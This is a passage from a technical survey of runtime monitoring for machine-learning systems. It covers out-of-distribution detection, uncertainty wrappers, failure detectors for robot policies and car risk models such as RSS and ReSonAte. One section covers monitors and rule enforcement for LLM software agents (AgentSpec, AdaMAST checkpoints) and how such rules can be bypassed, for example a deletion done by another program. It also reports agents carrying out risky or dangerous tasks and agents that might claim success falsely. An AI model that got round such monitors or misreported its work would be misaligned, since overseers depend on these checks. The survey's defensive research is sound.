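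A yes-or-no test treats (2.1, 1.5) and (4, 4) the same, although (2.1, 1.5) is barely outside its box. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many values fall outside each box and uses the lowest count as the score, which is 1 for (2.1, 1.5) and 2 for (4, 4). In a real network with hundreds of values, engineers can choose how many may fall outside.

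The evaluation used AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one, which is 50% for guessing. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, using values from several layers instead of only the one before the output raised AUROC from 83% to 90% for very different images, such as handwritten digits. For similar photographs of other categories, AUROC fell from 80% to 77%. The results for similar photographs are more relevant to a drone, which is more likely to meet an unfamiliar animal than a handwritten digit.

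### Confidence and disagreement

A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A confidence threshold usually applies to the highest of these probabilities. But the probabilities have to add up to 1 over the classes the model knows, even if the image shows something else. They also depend only on the gaps between the raw scores. The *energy*, −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), depends on their size as well. Here is an invented example with a network that knows only people, bicycles and cars:

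| Image | Raw scores (person, bicycle, car) | Probability of "person" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 16, 12, 11 | 97.6% | −16.0 |
| Deer | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | −6.0 |

The network is equally confident about both images, but it is wrong about the deer. A monitor that rejects images with energies above −10 would catch the error, but only because the deer's raw scores happen to be low.

Such confident errors are common. Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 95%. According to Ferreira and colleagues, confidence scores seem better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at detecting the model's errors.

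Uncertainty estimates come from comparing several predictions for the same image. An *ensemble* makes these predictions with several networks trained differently. If five of them give "person" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%, the average is 60%, but the wide spread shows that the prediction is uncertain. *Monte Carlo dropout* produces a similar spread from a single network by running it repeatedly with random neurons switched off. Both methods multiply the computing work, which is a problem on a small drone. They also miss errors shared by all the predictions, which can occur when, for example, the training data contained no overturned trucks.

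### Looking for contradictions

A real pedestrian doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second and then return, so a detection that flickers from frame to frame is suspect. Chen and colleagues, whose work both Cheng and Ferreira describe, also recorded which object sizes occur in which parts of the training images. Their monitor raises an alarm if the detector reports, say, a huge car near the horizon.

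Other checks compare outputs across sensors or tasks. A second camera can reveal an object that the detector missed in the first camera's image. If one model marks a stretch of road as empty and another detects a car there, at least one of them is wrong.

A detector's output can be consistent across frames and still be wrong, for example if it misses an overturned truck in every frame. Checks across frames also delay the alarm, because they require further images.

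### Estimating the chance of error from the conditions

Most of these methods produce a score with no direct meaning. An *uncertainty wrapper* instead estimates the probability that the model's answer is wrong, without access to the model's internal values. It relies on a division described in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018), in which errors can come from the model's own limits, from poor input data, or from using the model outside its intended scope.

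For a traffic sign recogniser built for Germany, the wrapper can use the car's GPS position to check whether the car is within that scope. It assesses input quality with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about conditions such as rain, haze and dirt on the lens. Each path through the questions ends in a *leaf*, one combination of conditions. Engineers run images with known answers through the tree and count the model's errors in each leaf.

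The wrapper reports a cautious upper limit on each leaf's error rate instead of the observed rate. If the true rate in a leaf is u, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent images is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.001 and solving for u gives a limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. For leaves with no observed errors, the limit is 3.4% with 200 images and 0.7% with 1,000.

A tree's estimates can also jump suddenly. If one of its questions is whether rainfall exceeds 5 millimetres per hour, the estimates for 4.9 and 5.1 millimetres may differ greatly. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses this problem.

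A car usually sees the same sign in many images as it approaches. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, let the recogniser's answers vote and then estimated the chance that the winning answer was wrong. They compared several ways of combining the estimates for single images. For three images with error probabilities of 10%, 5% and 20%, the simple rules give very different results:

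| Rule | Combined estimate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.1% | Assumes that the errors are independent |
| Take the lowest | 5% | Favours estimates that are too optimistic |
| Take the highest | 20% | Gains nothing from additional images |

Multiplying the uncertainties of individual images is dangerous because dirt on the lens affects every image. In the tests, it made the estimates far too optimistic. The proposed solution is a second decision tree that also uses the number of images so far, the number of different answers they produced, the share that agreed with the vote, and how certain those agreeing answers were.

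Voting reduced the error rate over series of ten images from 7.89% to 5.57%. In 65.9% of cases, the new wrapper could give its lowest limit on the error probability, 0.72%. Its estimates were also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.036 compared with 0.048 for the best simple rule.

The researchers added the rain, haze and dirt to the images artificially, and all the test cases were within the model's scope. The stated 99.9% confidence may also be too high, because such a limit assumes independent images and the calibration data contained many versions of the same signs. A more basic weakness is that the single-image wrapper gives the same estimate for any two images in the same conditions, even if one shows an ordinary sign and the other a type of sign the model was not trained on.

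### Checking that the expected features are active

In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues published a monitor that checks whether a landing model has detected the features it normally relies on. The model divides each image into 256 patches, represents each patch with 384 numbers, and uses these numbers to locate the four corners of the runway. The researchers assume that a visual feature corresponds to a direction in this 384-dimensional space, meaning a pattern across many of the numbers. They used the K-SVD algorithm to find 512 such directions, called *atoms*, and to approximate each patch as a combination of at most eight atoms.

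They then separated *content* (such as runway edges and markings) from *style* (such as the colours of a particular simulator). Their images came from two simulation tools and two satellite image services. They ranked the atoms by how much their activity varied across these four sources and labelled the half that varied least as content. For example, an atom active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches from the four sources probably represents content, while one active in 30%, 1%, 1% and 0% probably represents the look of one source.

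About 82% of the weight in the model's final calculation fell on content atoms. For a version trained from scratch, the share was 80% even though the median error was much larger (3.2 pixels against 1.9), so this share doesn't show how accurate a model is.

The monitor computes a probability that the image is within the model's scope:

p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ)

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The starting value b can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative, so the monitor treats an image as untrustworthy by default, and each active atom can only raise the probability that the image can be trusted. For example, let b be −3 and let the weights for a runway edge, a threshold marking and the horizon be 1.5, 2 and 1. If all three are active, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. If only the horizon is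 active, the sum is −2 and the probability is 12%.

The fitted monitor needed only 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of which were content atoms, and reached an AUROC of 0.96. An engineer can look at the image patches that activate each atom, so an alarm comes with a list of missing features. The AUROC measures only how well the monitor recognises crops without the runway's corners. The researchers also warn that if all four sources show clear skies, the method could mistake clear sky for content.

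### Explaining alarms in terms of driving conditions

A car's engineers may find "clear night, city street, poor visibility" more useful than a list of atoms. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that gives this kind of explanation. It uses eight conditions, including the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and the brightness and contrast of the image. During training, it groups similar conditions into *dataclouds*, each with a typical example called a prototype. A new situation belongs to a datacloud to a certain degree:

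μ = 1 / (1 + distance² / σ²)

The distance is measured from the prototype, and σ describes how spread out the datacloud is. The degree of membership is 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.1 at 3σ. The monitor is "fuzzy" because membership is gradual. Each datacloud has a rule that predicts whether the object detector will miss something in those conditions.

The monitor learned ten dataclouds for YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on a set of American driving images. Eight predicted reliable detection. The other two represented dark images of city streets on clear nights and certain images of city streets on overcast days. The researchers then wrote an ODD that excluded these two unreliable groups, which left 87% of the validation images.

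They then tested the monitor on the remaining images. It wrongly rejected only 1.4% of them, but it also caught few errors. It correctly rejected 1.75% of images and accepted another 39.7% in which the detector had missed an object. When it raised an alarm, the detector had missed something in 55% of cases, compared with 41% of images overall. Raising alarms at random caught more errors, but only because it produced many more alarms. Only about a dozen images contained a miss that the researchers classed as hazardous, and the monitor caught none of them.

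Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain because the ODD already excluded the worst conditions. That may be true of the hazardous misses, but the model missed objects in four out of ten images, which left many errors for a monitor to catch. The comparison with other monitors is also inexact. Caught and missed errors should add up to the same total for each monitor, but the published totals range from 40% to 47%. The method looks more useful for choosing operating conditions before release than for detecting errors on the road.

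### Why whole-image methods transfer poorly to object detection

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which give one answer per image. A drone's person detector draws a box around each object and gives a separate answer for each box. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) explains why this difference matters.

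The internal values depend not only on the object but also on the size of the box and whether the edge of the image cuts it off. In the researchers' simplified example, familiar objects have an average distance score of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones. Unfamiliar objects score 2 points higher on average in each size, and all the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. Within one size, an unfamiliar object outscores a familiar one 92% of the time. If the monitor ignores size, half of the comparisons are between boxes of different sizes. An unfamiliar object then nearly always outscores a familiar one if it is in the small box, but nearly always scores lower if it is in the large box. This reduces the AUROC from 92% to 71%.

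The background can also distort test results, because the standard tests take familiar and unfamiliar objects from different photo collections, and a method can score well by recognising the style of the photographs. The choice of layer matters more in a detector than in a plain classifier, because a detector's later layers serve only to find the known classes and may discard whatever distinguishes a giraffe from a horse.

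The PLUM method averages the values inside the box at the last layer before these specialised ones, and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class. It then ranks this distance only against those of familiar objects whose boxes are similar in size and have the same contact with the image edge. Like conformal prediction, this ranking limits the false-alarm rate for each kind of box if the new boxes resemble the reference boxes. In one image, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence. PLUM ranked the giraffe in the lowest 0.2% of familiar objects, while a real horse ranked at 92%. PLUM's AUROC ranged from 91.5% to 97.5% across four standard tests.

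PLUM checks whether an object belongs to any known class, but not whether the detector chose the right one. A pedestrian labelled as a car can pass because its values may be close to those of other pedestrians. If the detector misses the pedestrian, PLUM has no bounding box to check.

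## Monitoring learned robot policies and software agents

A person detector processes each image separately, so a monitor can judge each result by itself. A learned *policy* turns images into actions, and each action changes what the camera sees next. The most general policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and compute a robot's movements. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFE* success rates of up to 80–90% on tasks from a VLA's training and 30–60% on new ones.

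Small errors build up over a run. If a policy has a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 200 steps without one. In practice the errors aren't independent, because an error such as a crooked grip can put the robot in a situation its training didn't cover, where the next error is more likely.

Disagreement between predictions is a warning sign in a perception model, but it is harder to interpret in a robot policy. A policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two very different plans when nothing is wrong. A run can also fail without any single bad movement, for example when the robot stalls or slowly drifts away from its task.

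### Comparing plans and watching for progress

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) divides failures into erratic behaviour and lack of progress, and combines a different detector for each into a monitor called Sentinel.

The first detector, STAC, uses the overlap between successive plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out the first eight and then plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. STAC draws many plans from the policy each time and measures the statistical distance between the two sets. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right both times, the distance is close to zero, even though two individual plans may differ widely. If nearly all the plans go left the first time and nearly all go right the next, the distance is large.

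STAC adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a conformal threshold. This threshold is set from successful runs so that about 5% of similar runs cause a false alarm.

A robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place has consistent plans, so STAC misses the failure. The second detector sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The prompt includes a description of the task, the time elapsed, the time limit and a question about whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia considers this delay acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs immediate attention, while an erratic one may hit something. When GPT-4o received only a single image instead of the video, it classed every run as a failure.

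Sentinel is calibrated only on successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for a real robot. Agia tested it with objects whose size or position differed from the policy's training. When two simulated robots had to close a box, STAC detected 99% of the erratic failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. Adding the vision-language model raised these figures to 100% and 13%, which lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%. Adding the model was worthwhile in tests where most failures were a lack of progress, because STAC alone caught 44% of failures there and the combination caught 93%.

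On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The sample is so small that a monitor that detects only 74% of failures would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. Ten calibration runs are also too few for a 5% limit on false alarms, which requires at least 19.

Drawing many plans also takes time. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten plans instead of one slowed one VLA by a factor of 1.5 and another by a factor of 2.2.

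### Reading the policy's internal values

A vision-language-action model (VLA) computes thousands of internal values for every movement, and a monitor can read them with almost no extra computation. Gu and colleagues noticed that when a VLA was failing, the values in its last layer moved into the same region whatever the task. They trained a small network, SAFE, to turn these values into a failure score. They trained it on successful and failed runs from several tasks, each labelled only with its outcome.

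SAFE was tested in simulation and on 13 real robot-arm tasks, each with 30 successful and 30 failed runs. Some tasks were held back from training. On the held-back simulated tasks, SAFE's better version reached an average AUROC of 78%, compared with 74% for the best older method.

*Progress probes* need no failed runs. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fitted a linear formula that uses a VLA's internal values to estimate what share of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate, r, with the share that should remain after t seconds if successful runs take T seconds on average:

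score = r − (1 − t/T)

If T is 20 seconds and the estimate after 10 seconds is 0.8, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the robot is behind schedule.

The probe learned from 300 successful runs on six simulated tasks. The researchers then compared it with other monitors on the same 600 new runs, half of them failures. Robometer, one of the alternatives, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The detection rates below allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs:

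| Monitor | Failed runs used in training | Failures detected by halfway | Failures detected by the end | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0 | 19% | 64% | 0.03 ms |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 300 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| SAFE, without memory | 300 | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| Robometer, adapted to these tasks | 300 | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

On average, the probe raised its alarm 60% of the way through a failed run, compared with 53% for the version of SAFE with memory and 75% for the version without.

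Part of the probe's success may come from elapsed time alone. Once a run has lasted longer than T, the score keeps rising even if the estimate is right. After 30 seconds, for example, the expected share is −0.5, so an estimate of zero, meaning the task is finished, still gives a score of 0.5. Failed runs in such tests typically continue until the time limit, so a plain timer might also catch many of them, but the comparison doesn't include one.

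In 120 runs on a real robot, the probe did well at stacking blocks (AUROC 0.87) but worse than chance at pouring coffee beans without spilling any (0.26). Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a few spilled beans barely change the VLA's internal values. They rank the probe first, with an average of 0.78 over the six tasks. However, its six published figures average 0.72, which is below the 0.76 average for FAIL-Detect, an older method that also needs no failed runs.

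### Finding the moment of failure

Most failed runs start well. A robot may grasp a carrot correctly and then miss the bowl, but SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, also use only whole-run labels, but their training method searches for the moment that matters. It applies two rules:

- The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
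- Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise must exceed the average before it by a set margin.

If the scores in a failed run are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the sharpest rise is at the fourth step, and the average score is 0.13 before that step and 0.75 from it onward. The training method therefore treats the fourth step as the start of the failure.

The researchers report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. On simulated tasks held back from training, it ranged from 71% to 89% for three VLAs. On a real robot arm, it was 91% for new tasks with cubes and 97% for new kitchen tasks. These results are averages over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. At those rates, a robot working alone would make many needless stops.

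To measure warning time, they had GPT-5.2 mark when each failure began in the simulation videos. For the failures their monitor detected, its alarm came before this mark by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length. On new tasks with one VLA, the alarm from the version of SAFE without memory came after the mark by 27% of the run's length.

### Predicting the effect of a planned movement

A robot arm can look fine just before it knocks over a glass, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) assesses planned movements before the robot makes them. One network, trained on successful and failed runs, summarises a camera image as a list of numbers and gives it a risk score. A second network uses that list and the planned movements to predict what the list will be after the robot moves. ReAP scores the predicted list in the same way as the current one, and either score can trigger an alarm.

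ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80% over four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. The first alarm came 41% of the way through a failed run, with missed failures counted as 100%. On a real robot, balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The prediction added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 milliseconds the policy itself took.

The prediction depends on the planned movements. When Liu and colleagues swapped in movements from another run of the same task, the prediction's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. But adding the prediction to the score for the current image raised balanced accuracy by only about three percentage points in three of the four simulated settings, and lowered it by one point in the fourth. Older methods had higher balanced accuracy than the complete monitor, ReAP, in three of the four settings. ReAP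 ranked first in all four only on a measure that also rewards early alarms. In the real-robot tests, the researchers recorded the alarms without acting on them, so the results don't show whether stopping the robot would have prevented the failures.

### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

Liu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 69% for SAFE, while Park and colleagues report 78–82% for the same version monitoring the same VLA on the same ten simulated tasks. Each team used its own runs and range of false-alarm limits. STAC's results vary even more. It worked well on Agia's box-closing task, but in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations its AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing.

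Warning times aren't comparable either. Agia reports seconds from the start of the run, Liu and colleagues report a share of the run and count missed failures, and Park and colleagues measure from the start of the failure and exclude missed ones. The only fair comparisons are between monitors tested on the same runs, as in the table above.

### Rules for software agents

A software agent built on a language model reads an instruction, chooses an action, observes the result and then chooses the next action. Its actions are messages and *tool calls*, requests to other programs to do things such as run code or transfer money.

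Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent works. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. This one makes the agent ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. AgentSpec can check rules before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes, and each check takes milliseconds.

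In one test, a coding agent received 750 risky requests of 25 kinds. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. For two kinds of request, the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those two kinds, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

In a second test, a household robot agent without the rules completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as ones that would break objects. With the rules, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.

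Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks that appeared in the tests. The results therefore show that the language can express useful rules, but not how well a set of rules would cover dangers its writers hadn't thought of. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the coding agent from a tenth of the examples. Those rules caught 87% of the risky programs among the rest.

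### Checkpoints during a task

Many agent failures break no safety rule, such as repeating a failed tool call unchanged or submitting a repair without testing it. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) present AdaMAST, a system that compiles a list of such failures from each agent's past traces. Language models propose named failure types, and the list is ready for use once four language-model annotators apply it consistently. Lists for different kinds of task overlapped by only 14% on average, so each new agent or kind of work needs its own list.

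The agent pauses at set points in a task, such as after a tool call or before submitting its work, and checks its recent steps against the list. If it finds a failure, it can try to repair it up to three times. If the failure remains, the agent must report it instead of claiming success.

Cemri and colleagues tested this on 50 software bugs with two coding agents. They ran Claude Code three times on each bug and SWE-agent once:

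| What the agent checks against | Bugs fixed by Claude Code | Bugs fixed by SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| No added checkpoints | 64.0% | 50% |
| Its own free-text criticism | Not tested | 60% |
| A fixed list of 14 failure types | 67.3% | 68% |
| A list from its own past traces | 70.7% | 70% |

For SWE-agent, most of the gain came from having checkpoints and some kind of list. The tailored list outperformed the fixed one by a single bug.

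These figures measure how many bugs the agents fixed, not how often a checkpoint catches a failure or raises a false alarm. Another of the team's experiments suggests that false alarms would be common. In 85 finished runs by a third coding agent, the median number of failure types found was four in failed runs and three in successful ones. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it found a failure type would therefore interrupt at least half of the successful runs. The agent also checks its own work, so whatever caused a mistake may also cause the agent to miss it.

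### What carries over from physical systems

A runtime check has the same basic parts for a software agent as for a robot. The log of tool calls is the trace, the rules are the specification, each check returns a verdict, and the response may be to stop or to ask the user. Rules about order carry over directly. For example, (¬delete until backup) requires the agent to make a backup and forbids it to delete anything before then. Monitoring a software agent is in some ways easier, because a log can contain the exact commands without sensor noise, and a bank transfer, unlike a moving car, can wait for the user's answer.

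Software agents lack a physical model. The factory robot's monitor can calculate when to brake from speed, reaction time and braking rate. No such equation gives how close an agent is to leaking a password, so engineers can't put a safety margin around that harmful state, which the agent may reach with a single tool call.

Harm is also harder to define because it depends on context. Wang and colleagues note that a hospital may forbid an agent to adjust drug doses by itself, while a research laboratory may allow it. In their money-transfer example, "Bob" could be the user's son or a new employee with the same name. The tool call might look identical in both cases, so monitoring requires information from outside the trace.

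The range of possible actions is also open-ended. SMOF could list all six combinations of arm position and speed band for a robot, but an agent that can run code can run any program. A rule that blocks one deletion command will miss a program that deletes files in another way. It is safer to list what is allowed, as AgentSpec does with trusted websites and with objects that a robot may pour water on. This blocks unforeseen actions, including harmless ones.

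## Estimating risk in the current situation

Dynamic risk assessment estimates how much a problem matters in the present situation, which a monitor's alarm doesn't show. Schneider and colleagues divide it into three steps: choosing which features of the situation to observe, projecting them into the future under some assumptions, and rating the result.

A car can use the risk rating as a limit while it plans a path, as a check on a finished plan, or as a reason to change a setting such as its following distance. It can also keep driving with a minor fault on an empty road, where a car designed for the worst case would have stopped.

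### Time to collision

The simplest method observes the gap to the car ahead and the two speeds, assumes that neither speed changes, and rates the situation by the time left:

time to collision = gap / (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

A car driving at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind one driving at 20, has a time to collision of 30 / 5 = 6 seconds. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second, the gap never closes and the time to collision is infinite, even if the gap is only 5 metres. Driving that close is still dangerous because the car ahead might brake.

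### The safe distance in RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes that the car ahead will brake hard at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the minimum following distance as

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's own speed and u the speed of the car ahead. In the worst case, the car is accelerating at a when the one ahead brakes, and it goes on accelerating for the whole response time ρ. The first two terms are the distance it covers in that time, and the third is its braking distance at its weakest guaranteed braking rate, b. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the car ahead at the hardest rate it might use, B.

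Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an RSS software library, suggests starting values of 1 second for ρ and 3.5, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. With both cars at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the terms are

13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1 = 41 metres

The usual distance in Germany at that speed is 25 metres. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the car may be accelerating. Without that assumption, the formula gives 26 metres.

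When the gap falls below d, the car must brake at b or harder once its response time is over, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one ahead, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than B and doesn't roll backwards. The aim of RSS is that the car should never cause a crash, but it can't avoid every crash that others cause. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

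The full method also calculates a sideways distance. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. The result is a yes or a no and does not indicate how likely or how bad a crash would be.

### How much depends on the brakes

Nobody in the following car knows B. Intel's suggested 8 metres per second squared comes from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, but according to the same page, modern cars can brake at up to 12. Using 12 would raise the 41 metres to 45. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, because if B is unlimited, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic can't flow.

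The car's own braking matters far more. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated distances for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. These are some of their results, with braking rates as multiples of g, or 9.8 metres per second squared:

| Hardest braking by the car ahead | Own car can brake at only 0.05 g, as on ice | Own car can brake at 0.3 g | Own car can brake at 0.6 g |
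|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 1 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| No limit | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

A car that calculates its following distance from fixed values for good brakes and a dry road would keep 41 metres behind a car that can brake at 1 g. If it met ice while the car ahead still had grip, it would need 695 metres. If the values were fixed for ice instead, the car would leave a 28-second gap even on a warm summer day, and other drivers would immediately pull into the gap.

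One remedy is to infer the limits from other vehicles' past movements, as the prediction system in *SafeCast* (2025) does. This makes the values less cautious and more realistic on average. But past movements show only how hard a driver has braked so far, and the car may be able to brake harder when a child runs out.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small regions, such as "flat, dry, 54 to 56 miles per hour" or "hill with ice patches". Engineers prove a safe distance for each region based on its worst case, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. The proof holds for certain within a region, but it is uncertain whether the car has picked the right region.

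Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give too short a distance because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the rear car holds its speed for 1 second and then brakes at 8. The rear car travels 5 metres less before stopping, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the front car slows first, and the gap shrinks by 4 metres before it grows again, so cars that started 3 metres apart would collide. The original proof assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes, and Koopman and colleagues added a term for the opposite case.

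Some risks don't fit a worst-case calculation. If autonomous cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, city traffic would stop. Human drivers judge this risk from context, and Koopman and colleagues suggest doing the same by varying the probability assigned to a child running out. It would be low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and very high when a ball has just rolled into the road. The researchers left the mathematics to future work.

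### ReSonAte: a risk figure from a bow-tie diagram

Engineers in many industries draw *bow-tie diagrams* to show how an accident could happen. Threats are on the left, the loss of control they could cause (the *top event*) is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines can stop the sequence. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) turns the diagram into a risk calculation that a vehicle can repeat as it drives.

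Their example is a simulated car with one hazard, an obstruction on the road. The threats are pedestrians crossing and other vehicles in the way. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car. If it fails, the car approaches the obstruction too fast, which is the top event. The second barrier is radar-based automatic emergency braking. If that fails too, the car crashes.

For any chain of events, the rate of the later event e₂ is the rate of the earlier event e₁ multiplied by the chance that every barrier between them fails:

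R(e₂ | s) = R(e₁ | s) × (1 − P(b₁ | s)) × … × (1 − P(bₙ | s))

P(b | s) is the probability that barrier b works in state s. The state includes the weather, known faults and the outputs of the monitors, so the result changes whenever they do. If several threats lead to the top event, their contributions add up. Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

| | Clear day, cameras working | Rain, blurred camera |
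|---|---|---|
| Threats per minute | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the driving network copes | 90% | 60% |
| Unsafe approaches per minute | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Chance that emergency braking prevents a crash | 80% | 70% |
| Collisions per minute | 0.03 | 0.18 |

If collisions occur at a rate of λ per minute, the chance of at least one in the next minute is 1 − e^(−λ). This is 3% on the clear day and 16% in the rain.

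Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barrier probabilities by simulation. To test one barrier, they ran scenes containing only the threat it guards against and counted how often it failed. If the barrier fails in k of n scenes with a certain condition, its estimated chance of success is 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). For example, 11 failures in 48 scenes give an estimate of 76%. The estimate never reaches 100%, and even ten successes in ten scenes give 92%.

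The driving network's success depended on seven monitor outputs: a blur detector and an occlusion detector for each of three cameras, and a monitor for unfamiliar images. Testing every combination would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effect of each output separately and combined them by assuming independence. For two conditions, the rule is

P(b | s₁, s₂) = P(b | s₁) × P(b | s₂) / P(b)

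If the barrier works 90% of the time overall, 75% of the time with a blurred camera and 80% of the time in poor light, the rule gives 67% when the camera is blurred and the light is poor. But if the barrier works 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time under each of two favourable conditions, the rule gives an impossible 113% for both together, so the two conditions can't be independent in the way the rule requires.

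### How well ReSonAte's estimates matched the crashes

Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's estimates with the results of 608 simulated drives in varying weather, some with blurred, blocked or overexposed cameras. The drives averaged 0.83 collisions per minute. The logarithm of the probability of the observed collisions was −709.8 under ReSonAte's changing estimates and −740.7 under a fixed rate of 0.83. This is strong evidence that the estimates are informative, especially since the fixed rate was calculated from the same drives. But the difference of 30.9 is spread over 608 drives, so ReSonAte made the outcome of a typical drive only about 5% more probable than the fixed rate did. ReSonAte also tended to overestimate the collision rate when its estimate exceeded one per minute.

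The test used the same simulator that had supplied the probabilities, and a few of the weather scenes appear to have served both purposes.

In the second example, a simulated underwater vehicle followed a pipeline past obstacles. When one of its thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The estimate fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. Both changes were in the right direction, but the figures came from a single run, and the researchers were still checking them against larger numbers of simulations.

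The risk calculation itself took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that fed it raised the time for one processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres in the additional time.

### SINADRA: clues from the surroundings

ReSonAte's threat rates give little information about what a particular driver will do next. A driver following another car slows down on seeing a pedestrian at a crossing, before the car ahead has braked. At that moment the time to collision may still be infinite.

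*SINADRA* (2020), a paper from Fraunhofer, criticises existing methods for leaving out this kind of environmental knowledge. Its framework uses a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to link factors such as the road layout, weather, lighting, traffic rules and interactions between road users. The software identifies the type of situation, uses the network to estimate what other road users intend to do, generates a range of paths they might take, and rates the risk.

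Here is one update, with invented numbers. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard within the next few seconds in 1% of ordinary situations. A pedestrian is waiting at the kerb in 40% of the situations where it is about to brake hard, and in 5% of the others. Once the car's camera detects a waiting pedestrian, the probability of hard braking becomes

(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 7.5%

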